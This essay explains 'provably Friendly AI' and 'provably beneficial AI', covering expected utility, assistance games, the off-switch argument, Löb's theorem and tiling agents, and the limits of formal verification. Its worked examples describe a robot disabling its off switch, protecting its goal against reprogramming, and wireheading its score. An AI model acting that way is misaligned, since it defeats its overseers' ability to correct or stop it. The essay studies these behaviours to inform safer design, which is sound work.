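# "Provably beneficial AI" and "provably Friendly AI": what assistance-game theorems establish

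## Utility functions, priors and what a theorem can guarantee

"Provably Friendly AI" and "provably beneficial AI" refer to two attempts to establish mathematically that an artificial intelligence is safe. A provably Friendly AI has a mathematical proof that it pursues its intended goal and keeps doing so as it rewrites itself. This was the goal of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Provably beneficial AI" is a later phrase from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. He uses it for AI covered by a theorem that humans are better off with the machine, given stated assumptions. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he and other academics founded at Berkeley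 in 2016.

Both groups took their vocabulary from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A single domestic example can introduce most of it.

### Utility, belief and choice

A household robot has to bring its owner a drink. She prefers either coffee or tea, and the robot does not know which. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, say 10 if she gets her favourite and 2 if she gets the other drink. The robot's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence, here 70 percent that she prefers coffee and 30 percent that she prefers tea. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For bringing coffee that is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and for bringing tea it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore brings coffee.

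Then the owner takes the teapot out of the cupboard. Suppose tea lovers do this on 80 percent of mornings and coffee lovers on 10 percent. *Bayesian updating* multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for tea, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for coffee) and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that the owner is a tea lover rises to 0.24/0.31, or about 77 percent. Tea is now worth 8.2 and coffee 3.8, so the robot brings tea.

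A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for everything the agent might observe. The policy "always bring coffee" has an expected utility of 7.6, while "bring tea if the teapot comes out, otherwise coffee" has 8.96. The gain of 1.36 is the value of seeing whether the teapot comes out. Free information never has negative value for an ideal expected-utility maximiser, since the agent can always act as it would have without it.

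*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this way of describing agents from Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth. In the framework von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the standard reason for accepting this condition (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, using time and energy only to end up back where they started.

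Uncertainty about the goal does not by itself change how the robot acts. If the robot could never learn about its owner's taste, it would act exactly like a robot with a fixed utility of 7.6 for coffee and 4.4 for tea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this equivalence is well known for standard decision problems but fails once the machine can gather evidence about its goal, an exception on which much of Russell's program depends.

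So far the owner has only been a source of evidence. In a *game* she also makes choices, and in a game with a shared payoff both players receive the same number. Russell's group calls it an assistance game when that number is the owner's utility, which she knows and the robot does not. Suppose she now uses the teapot purely as a signal, and the trouble of lifting it down subtracts half a point from the payoff. If both players understand that the teapot means tea, she lifts it only when she wants tea, the robot never makes a mistake, and the average payoff rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.5 = 9.85. This pair of strategies is the optimal joint policy, the one with the highest expected shared payoff. The owner teaches and the robot learns, although the payoffs don't explicitly reward either. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this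 effect as a key property of such games.

The last piece is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single agent acts over many steps in a world it can only partly see. At each step the agent acts, the world changes with probabilities that depend on its present state and the action, and the agent gets a new observation. A *reward function* scores each step, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, often with later ones counting for less. Our robot can see the kitchen but not the owner's taste. It doesn't need to remember every past breakfast, because its current probabilities and the visible state of the kitchen contain everything in that history that matters for the next choice. The theorems can therefore use the machine's *belief* in place of its memories.

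### Why a fixed goal gives reasons to avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Whether that would work depends on how much utility the machine would lose by being switched off.

Suppose a robot has a simpler, fixed utility function, worth 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. There is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way to the kitchen. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 9.5. If it disables the switch first, the delay lowers its utility by 0.1, but its expected utility is 9.9, so it disables the switch. No term in the calculation refers to survival, and the designer need not have given the robot a survival instinct. *The shutdown problem* quotes Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" from a 2019 book. He had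 used the same robot three years earlier in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he called self-preservation a "logical consequence" of having a purpose at all.

By the same reasoning, the robot would protect its goal. Suppose the owner plans to reprogram it to make tea. The robot can judge that future only by its present utility function, which gives almost no value to a future self devoted to tea. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. An agent that allowed such a change would end up working against everything it had cared about. He allows three exceptions, in which an agent might change its own utility function. The function might refer to its own stored contents, so that altering them scores well. Storing it might take so many resources that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. In a conflict, an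 agent might also gain by visibly giving itself a desire to retaliate, to deter its opponents.

"Logical consequence" is a little too strong, because our robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it reduced its utility by 0.6 instead of 0.1. The argument applies only to a machine that represents the switch in its model of the world, has some way to disable it, and expects to lose less by disabling it than by leaving it alone. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, is more careful and defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". It is also unclear which machines are expected-utility maximisers. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become so, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and a system that inspects itself will have reason to remove them. This is a plausible argument that such systems face pressure towards consistency,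 but the consistency theorem behind it does not show that any particular design will become an expected-utility maximiser.

Still, the arithmetic refutes the common reply that a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody programs it to value its own existence. It also explains why the two groups wanted different proofs. A machine's tendency to protect its goal is welcome if the goal is right but dangerous if the goal is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's institute hoped to get the goal right and then prove that it would persist. Russell came to think that giving a machine a fixed, fully specified goal was the mistake, and proposed machines that serve a human objective they are uncertain about. Such a machine still has one fixed aim, serving the human, and Omohundro's argument about goal protection applies to that aim too.

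### Theorems about models and proofs about programs

A theorem connects assumptions to a conclusion. The proof secures the connection and leaves open whether the assumptions hold in any actual kitchen.

The teapot example shows how much this can matter. Free information never hurts an ideal maximiser, and the robot calculated that watching the teapot was worth 1.36. But suppose the owner is rearranging her cupboards, and the teapot comes out on half of all mornings whatever she wants to drink. The watching policy then averages 6.0, while ignoring the teapot and always bringing coffee would have earned 7.6. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot has the right probabilities for its owner's behaviour, which this robot did not. An owner who wants cocoa is a worse case. The prior gave cocoa zero probability, and updating only multiplies probabilities, so cocoa stays at zero however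 often she pushes the cup away.

Computer scientists argued about this gap long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that mathematicians can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which have causal effects in physical machines. He concluded that complete reliability was "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise replied the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepting Fetzer's distinction but not his pessimism. He argued that when people apply mathematics by modelling, their theorems are about the model, and correspond to facts about the world to the extent that the model is faithful. People usually can't prove that a model is faithful, so they test it by using it to make predictions. Barwise called forgetting the difference between a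 model and the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification".

Barwise has the stronger argument. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's standard would make physics impossible too, since Newton's propositions are also theorems about a mathematical model, yet they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

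The microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system, shows what verification can achieve at its best. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that its C code meets an abstract specification. *seL4*, the article that reported the proof, lists in its abstract what they assumed to be correct, namely the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the boot code alone comes to about 1,200 lines that a kernel programmer would normally count as part of the kernel. Gerwin Klein, who works on the kernel, told Paulson that the developers still test the parts the proof assumes, configurations it does not cover, timing, and whether the interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that, so far, bugs have not turned up in the verified code itself.

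The seL4 proof is about the source code of a particular program, whereas the assistance-game theorems are about an ideal player with a prior and a payoff. To apply one of these theorems to a machine, an engineer would need to show that the machine's software computes the ideal player's strategy, and that the prior and the model of the human fit the people the machine serves. The methods used on seL4 might help with the first task, but the second is empirical, and further proof about the software will not settle it.

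Both groups acknowledged this. MIRI conceded it in the title of a 2013 paper, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The paper's opening example is a 1979 encryption scheme. Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert the encryption only if they could factor a certain large number. Cryptographers call such schemes "provably secure", but the proof doesn't protect someone whose key has been copied. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell promised benefit only in simple cases and "under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". By 2022 he was specifying that the robot's nonnegative value to humans depends on the support and bias of its prior, meaning which human objectives the prior leaves possible and how far it leans towards the wrong ones. In the cocoa drinker example, the support is inadequate because the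 prior rules out the drinker's actual objective.

### Four questions to put to a proof

A reader therefore learns little from the word "provably" until four things are clear. All four are clear for the seL4 proof, so it is a useful standard to compare the two AI programs against.

1. What is the proof about? It may concern an abstract game, a design, or the text of a program. For seL4 it is the C code of one kernel.

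2. What property does it establish? The seL4 developers proved that the code behaves as the specification requires. They could not prove that the specification was the one they should have written, which is why they test the interface. For an AI meant to do what people want, writing the specification is most of the problem.

3. What does it assume? A long list is no disgrace. What matters is whether anyone can check the items, and how badly the conclusion fails when one of them is slightly off. The rearranged cupboards took the robot from a gain of 1.36 to a loss of 1.6.

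4. Does it still hold after the machine changes itself? The kernel does not rewrite its own code. When its developers alter it they have a different program, and they must extend the proof to the new parts before they can rely on it again. A machine that redesigns itself, or builds its successor, would have to do that work on its own behalf, using its own standards of proof to judge a mind that may be more capable than the one doing the judging.

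## What "provably Friendly AI" was meant to prove

Yudkowsky gave his clearest description of the proof he wanted in a short blog comment. He was replying to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and colleague at the Singularity Institute, who had discussed "provably Friendly AI" in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010). Yudkowsky said Goertzel had the wrong proof in mind. The proofs would cover only the AI's own thinking, which happens inside a highly deterministic computer chip. Nobody would try to prove that the AI has good effects on the physical universe. One would try to prove that "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs" and that it will "provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies".

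The claim is only that the AI will *try* to maximise the goal, so it may fail. It tries *given its beliefs*, which may be false. A household robot that brings tea because it wrongly thinks its owner wants some still has the property. The words in brackets require each version of the AI to pass on both the goal and the duty to preserve it. If a proof showed only that the robot's next version would keep the goal, that version could build a third one that doesn't.

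In *What I Think, If Not Why*, his December 2008 list of positions, Yudkowsky had already described a guarantee that would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". It applied to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions and explicitly excluded external consequences, so limiting the claim this way was not a retreat under criticism.

The phrase "provably Friendly" suggests more than that, and it may not have been Yudkowsky's. In 2013, MIRI reported that it had looked for an example of him using the phrase and found none, although a reader later found "provably correct Friendly AI" in a 2008 post. In other passages the reader found, Yudkowsky used "provably" to describe the AI's changes to itself. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase because people so often mistook it for a promise of certain safety.

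### Choosing the goal and keeping it

"Friendly" originally described behaviour. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for AI systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, whatever mechanism produces those actions. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. Its programmers would have to give it the purpose behind the rules, since they couldn't tell it what to do in every situation. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

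Nothing in this definition is ready for a proof. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described three problems, of which only the first might be open to proof. The first was to maintain an "abstract invariant", a feature of the AI's goal system that stays the same through every rewrite. The second was to choose something good for the AI to do. The third, and hardest, was to design an invariant that would not lead the AI to wipe out the human species. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might have a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought that maintaining the invariant was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but his later work did not support this judgement.

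Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was Yudkowsky's proposal for what the AI should do. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A follows Fred's request but doesn't give him the diamond he wanted. CEV extends this distinction to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. This resembles the deference that Russell's group later studied, but it was a design rule stated in prose, with no theorem to support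 it.

CEV also complicates the idea of a permanent goal. People's extrapolated wishes might be for a different AI altogether, and the 2008 list describes a process that ends by producing new code to overwrite the current AI. The AI would then have to preserve a procedure for finding the goal, and only for as long as the procedure's results favored keeping it.

The intended proof would take "this goal function" as given, so it would not show that CEV, or any other goal, was a good choice. The same theorem could hold for an AI devoted to smiley faces. Yudkowsky's 2004 list of ways to wipe out the human species includes building an AI that preserves its invariant by deduction, with near certainty, when its makers have misunderstood what the invariant does. In 2008 he expected an unFriendly AI to reach goal stability too. Its values might drift while it improved itself haphazardly, but they would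 freeze forever once it became clever enough to guarantee its own modifications. A proof of persistence is therefore worth having only if the other half of the program, choosing the goal, succeeds, because otherwise the proof makes the mistake permanent.

### Why a proof rather than a test

The case for proof depends on how many times the AI changes itself. Suppose each rewrite of its code has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. After a million rewrites, the goal has about a 37 percent chance of being intact. After a billion, it has almost no chance. For the goal to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk per rewrite has to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing can't establish a risk that low, because it would take about 300 billion test rewrites without a failure to support it at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

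In a 2005 mailing-list message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He was thinking of chip design, where engineers supply the key intermediate results and a machine verifies the proof. The axioms may still be wrong, but all of an AI's rewrites of itself share that one risk, so it does not grow with their number. He repeated the argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a June 2013 post, adding that the purpose was not "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He had in mind proofs for only certain rewrites at certain stages of development, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.

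This argument is strong for a machine that rewrites itself a billion times, but much weaker for one that changes ten times under human inspection. If each of those ten changes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the goal, the goal survives them all with a probability of 99 percent, and careful testing might be enough. So the demand for proof rests on a forecast that AI will improve itself in a very long series of steps that are too fast or too intricate for people to check.

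### A robot that cannot approve its own successor

The 2013 post announced a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that formalized part of the ambition. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with the same goal, which can then approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 obstructs the natural way to build such an agent.

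Suppose our robot's goal is that nobody gets scalded. It reasons in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of deduction covering arithmetic, computer programs and the kitchen. One part of the robot suggests actions, and another permits an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. The robot is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and rule but is better at suggesting actions.

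It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what they will be. If it could foresee them all, it would have little need of a cleverer successor. It has to reason in general:

1. The successor will pour boiling water only if T proves that pouring is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whenever the successor pours, pouring is safe.

The robot can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is the obstacle because of Löb's theorem, which applies to any theory T of the usual kind that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. For any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P.

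This follows from a self-referential argument. Let P be "boiling water does not scald", and suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". A technique from Kurt Gödel supplies a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". If T proved S, it would also prove that it proves S, and would therefore prove P. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". Combined with the initial assumption, that gives a proof in T of "if T proves S, then P". This is equivalent to S, so T does prove S. T therefore also proves that it proves S, and so it proves P.

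A theory that accepted the second line for every statement would thus prove every statement, including that boiling water does not scald. If T is consistent, it can't supply the second line, so the robot can't approve its successor this way. The same argument fails even for a successor with no improvements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), notes that an agent considering changes to its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

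The obstacle is not evidence that the successor is dangerous. If everything T proves is true, the successor is as safe as the robot that refuses to build it. The obstacle's first effect is to hinder self-improvement, because a designer who wants the AI to improve must either find a better rule or give up the guarantee by letting the AI make changes it has not proved safe.

### Ways around the obstacle

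One way to avoid this problem is to give each generation a slightly weaker theory than its parent's. T1 is a base theory, T0, plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axiom about T1, and so on. A robot that reasons in T10 can approve a successor that reasons in T9. But after ten generations the successor reasons in T0, and it can't approve another robot that does the same. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

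The tiling paper did better. According to Weaver's paper, two of the tiling paper's constructions produce an infinite sequence of agents in which each has a provable justification for activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a strength fixed at the start. The tiling paper also extended its formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. According to its abstract, the technical methods it uses avoid the obstacle but only partially address the underlying puzzles.

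Two larger gaps remained. The first was probability. In logic, a valid proof stays valid however many premises one adds, but new evidence can lower a probability, as it did when the teapot came out and the household robot's confidence in coffee collapsed. A robot may judge a successor's plan 99 percent likely to be safe, but the successor will learn more and may rightly reach a different figure. Separating the part that suggests from the part that verifies therefore works less well. The paper offered a "very crude" extension to probability and expected utility, and left the basic question open.

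The second gap was limited computing power. A real machine can't search every possible action for the best one, and if it accepts anything good enough, it may approve a mediocre successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed another criterion in 2003 for his Gödel machine, which replaces its own code once it has a proof that the replacement is better by its utility function. Yudkowsky thought this criterion was underspecified. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places the Gödel machine among the direct predecessors of current work on self-improvement.

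Another approach, considered in Weaver's paper, is to restrict which parts of its source code a machine may change. Goertzel had sketched a fuller version in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), named after a Chinese friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional parent to keep nagging it about its original goals. In his design, a fixed "goal evaluator" outside the AI scores possible futures. The AI may rewrite the programs that control its actions, make predictions and run searches, but not the basic structure that connects them. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system keeps its structure while pursuing its goal, provided the evaluator works properly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He posted the idea with only a partial proof.

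Goertzel's design avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't require the AI to prove that its new programs are right. It picks predictors by how well they would have done on past data. Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate the small risk of error at each change, and this statistical test brings it back. The design's fixed parts may limit the damage. Goertzel thought the hard problem lay in the evaluator, which would have to keep to the "spirit" of the original goal as the world changed.

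*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and offers two weaker logics that avoid it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for some that maximise expected utility.

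By then the purpose had also shifted. *Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 call for researchers to join Demski's project, treats tiling as a way to reject designs. An agent architecture is "no good" in some sense if an agent built on it would, given the choice, modify itself so that it no longer fits the architecture. Most existing decision theories fail this test. The test is useful, but passing it establishes much less than a proof about an actual AI's program would.

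### What MIRI thought a proof would be worth

MIRI was careful not to overstate how much confidence even a finished proof would deserve. Its 2013 post begins with Rabin's encryption scheme because cryptographers had already learned that the word "provable" can obscure a proof's assumptions. Rabin proved that breaking his scheme was as hard as factoring, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's security rested on an assumption.

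Then Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, pointed out an attack that the proof did not cover. If an adversary can trick the user into decrypting a message of the adversary's choosing, the scheme becomes much easier to break, because Rabin's own argument shows how to use the ability to decrypt in order to factor. Other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption or radiation while it runs an encryption system, and security proofs usually don't account for such measurements. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. One team published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme in 2007, and two years later another team broke it and exposed an error in the four-page proof.

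MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof has no mistakes. It thought the definition was a much worse problem for friendliness than for encryption, because defining friendliness requires a good deal of philosophy, at which humans are "notoriously bad". It also did not expect to verify a whole AI, and thought that perhaps only a top layer of control would be simple enough for formal proof.

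The post's summary is "If we prove it correct, it might work", followed by the claim that without a proof it definitely won't. The history of encryption supports the first claim well, but it doesn't show that an unproved system must fail. The second claim depends on Yudkowsky's argument that errors accumulate, which relies on the forecast that an AI will modify itself very many times.

### The world outside the chip

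Yudkowsky's comment persuaded Goertzel to change his summary, but it did not remove his main doubt. Goertzel distinguished an "internally" Friendly AI, which has the right goal and keeps it, from a "physically" Friendly one, which actually does people good. He gave the example of aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000. In that case, an AI could be provably Friendly internally and still get everyone killed. A proof can assume that no such aliens exist, but the theorem must then state that assumption. Even a proof about physical outcomes would depend on the physics of its day. Goertzel noted that somebody in the 1800s could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible from the physical laws as they were then understood.

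The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a related objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that "logical certainty is an illusion", because an agent based on proof must still assume a prior over the environments it might be in. He also pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning.

Yudkowsky's reply to Goertzel answers the objections about the aliens and Hibbard's prior. Both concern whether the AI's beliefs are true, which he never proposed to prove, since the proof was to hold "given its beliefs". Hibbard's remark about statistical learning is more damaging, because the intended theorem is about "this goal function" and assumes that someone can identify that function in the program. A system whose behaviour comes from training may have no identifiable code that represents the goal, and then the theorem would have no goal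 function to refer to.

A commenter on the tiling post similarly argued that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI, perhaps ten billion of comparable probability, that work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. The commenter said one might as well model it as the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that a formal account of an economy that builds another while preserving its basic prices would interest him too, and that research has to start somewhere. In the post, he had compared the work to chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a real chess program. He admitted that he could not be certain the analogy held for self-modifying AI.

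The comparison justifies studying the simple case, but it doesn't connect the guarantee to the people it was meant to benefit. Goertzel still worried that nobody knew how to formalise the connection between a Friendly program and a good outcome. The property Yudkowsky hoped to prove is defined in terms of an AI, a goal function and some beliefs, and it involves people only if the goal function refers to them.

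## How "provably beneficial" came into use and what it promises

Russell's early remarks about proof, like Yudkowsky's, concerned the design of the machine. In February 2014 he told the charity evaluator GiveWell that a powerful enough theorem-prover should in theory be able to examine a superintelligent agent's design and determine whether it is safe (GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). But experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally specify what such a design ought to do. The main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. Russell suggested gathering about a dozen researchers for a week or two, and expected that a published framework and some useful results would then take a few years.

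That November he commented on "The Myth of AI", a discussion on Edge.org, a website for essays and debates by scientists. He argued that researchers should stop aiming at pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He reasoned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee quickly will spill any amount of it to save a second. He didn't say what theorem would count as a proof of alignment.

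Russell also used the phrase in an essay for Edge, where he sketched how such a machine might behave. Its designers would give it very broad priors about human values and make it averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, it would talk with people at length and study their literature and history to find out what they want.

### Provably* beneficial*

The word "beneficial" replaced "aligned" in a set of slides by Russell, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The slides are undated, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a talk with that title on the morning of 3 January 2015.

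Russell's proposal was three lines: "Not just AI", "Provably* beneficial* AI" and "Yes, but how?" No footnote explains the asterisks, but he also put them in the phrase "what we* really* want", so they probably mark words that still needed a definition.

The slides show what Russell then thought a proof would have to cover. He asked whether anyone could guarantee the properties of systems that think further ahead than people do and can modify themselves arbitrarily. He wanted a formal theory of agents that could settle whether an agent objectively has a given goal and whether it can ever violate a given condition. His examples were whether an agent can modify its own primary goals and whether it can prevent others from modifying them. Russell was therefore asking about the danger of an agent keeping a bad goal, as well as the danger Yudkowsky's proof was meant to address, that of an agent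 losing a good one.

He also considered having a superintelligent verifier check each design before anyone deployed it. This helps only if checking an agent is easier than making decisions as well as the agent does, which he left as a question. If it isn't, the verifier must be about as capable as the agent, and people need a reason to trust the verifier.

Another slide, closer to Russell's later work, proposed *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, with theorems about "probably approximately aligned learning". The name echoes "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard kind of guarantee in machine learning theory that a learner has a high probability of getting close to the right answer. Russell also wanted to know how much humans could lose, depending on the machine's intelligence and how wrong it was about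 their payoff. Such a result would show whether the loss from a small error stays small as machines improve.

### Could a machine overwrite its goals?

In April 2015 Russell was still using the older wording, "provably aligned". In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he called it "deliberately provocative" because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to prove that a machine could learn most human values from behaviour. The machine might miss some details, he said, but as long as it had "the basics right", one should be able to show that it "cannot be very harmful".

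His argument from the previous November counts against this hope, since the details a machine misses are the ones it may push to extremes. In the same interview, he gave the example of a domestic robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven. The robot may understand nearly everything about making dinner but not how the family feels about the cat. Russell admitted he did not know whether more intelligent machines would need increasingly accurate value functions or wouldாcontinue to behave well with imperfect ones. So the central claim behind "provably aligned" was a conjecture, and his example made it look doubtful.

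He was more concrete about goals, asking whether one could prove that systems can never "overwrite their original goals as set by the humans", however smart they become. He started with DQN, a Google DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, as written, never changes its goal of maximising the score. But a machine with a robot arm might reach into the console and alter whatever produces the score, a behaviour researchers call wireheading. The proof about the code would still be valid even though the machine was doing something nobody wanted, so a useful proof would have to cover both the machine and its surroundings.

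Russell pointed to research on *cyber-physical systems*, which combine computers with physical equipment, for examples of such proofs. To prove that an air traffic control program prevents collisions, a mathematician writes down conservative limits on how airplanes can accelerate, then proves that no two airplanes collide whatever they do within those limits. The proof doesn't require predicting any airplane's path, and it applies to real airplanes as long as they stay within the limits. This is a good answer to the worry that proofs are only about models, but it is harder to apply to human values because nobody knows the limits of what people may turn out to want the way engineers know how sharply an airliner can turn.

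The interviewer also raised the objection that verifying AI might be mathematically impossible. Russell replied by citing Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If a machine could rewrite itself as any program, he said, nobody could prove that all the possible results have some desired property.

Turing's theorem rules out a universal checker but allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one for seL4. A machine that might rewrite itself into any program still can't be proved safe, because some programs are harmful and the claim would be false. A guarantee therefore has to restrict which rewrites can happen. Russell was moving towards this when he observed that an AI will base its next version on its existing program and its experience, so it need not be able to become every program. He said it was still largely unknown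 how far experience could influence the next design.

### Three principles in place of the old questions

In 2016 Russell spoke at a colloquium that MIRI organised. His slides, titled *AI: The Story So Far*, repeat the earlier three-line proposal, asterisks included, but give a new answer to "Yes, but how?" He dropped the verifier, the formal theory of agents and both questions about modifying goals. In 2015 he had listed "goal integrity" beside continued existence among the things that almost any machine would have reason to protect. In 2016 he listed only existence and resources, although this audience probably cared most about the topics he left out.

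He replaced them with what he called three simple ideas, which he later presented as principles for designing AI:

1. The robot has no objective except to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is its best source of information about them.

Under these principles the robot has no reason to survive except to help people. Its uncertainty about what they want gives it a reason to pay attention to them, but only because their behaviour is evidence of their preferences. The principle about behaviour most needs support from outside mathematics, because it is a claim about people.

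By 2019 Russell had changed "values" to "preferences". In the third principle he had also replaced "best source" with "source" and put an asterisk on "behavior". His view of uncertainty did not change. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty "turns out to be crucial" to building provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence.

The off switch was a case in which Russell could prove something. In 2016 he argued that a human will switch the robot off only if this leads to a better outcome by the human's true objective, so it is in the robot's interest to allow it. His January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, label this inference a "Theorem" and compare the result to the non-negative value of information. The inference depends on the human being right about when to switch the robot off.

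### The theorem Russell wanted

Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, another set of slides from January 2017, contains his clearest short definition of the phrase. Researchers first define a formal problem F and assume that the robot solves it "arbitrarily well". The "desired theorem" is that the human is provably better off with the robot. Researchers then gradually move the theoretical framework towards reality.

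Yudkowsky's intended proof involved people only if the AI's goal did. Russell's theorem would reach a conclusion about the people the machine serves, by comparing a human's life with the robot to her life without it. Unlike Yudkowsky's proof, it would not cover the robot rewriting itself.

"Better off" can mean better off on average or better off whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. In the earlier example, suppose the owner has no robot and makes her own drink, which leaves her with 7 after subtracting 3 for the trouble. A robot that always brings coffee is worth 7.6 on average, so before anyone knows her taste, she can expect to be better off with it. If she turns out to prefer tea, however, she gets only 2. If she and the robot use the teapot as a signal, she gets 10 as a coffee drinker and 9.5 as a tea drinker, so she gains either way. Both robots would satisfy a guarantee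 about averages, but only the second would satisfy one covering every possible preference. Russell's slide does not specify which he wanted. The guarantee must also require an actual gain, because a robot that switches itself off at once would satisfy a guarantee that its owner is no worse off.

The theorem assumes that the robot solves F arbitrarily well. If F is the right problem, greater ability brings the robot closer to the behaviour that the theorem covers, whereas a better optimiser with a badly chosen objective does more damage. But the assumption excludes every machine that solves F only approximately, which includes any that engineers are likely to build.

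Russell wanted this to become part of the definition of AI. He noted that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and has no need to add that they don't fall down. His list of unfinished work included the safety margin for a robot that may be unaware of some dimensions of human utility, like the robot whose prior left out cocoa. It also included the extension to several humans and robots.

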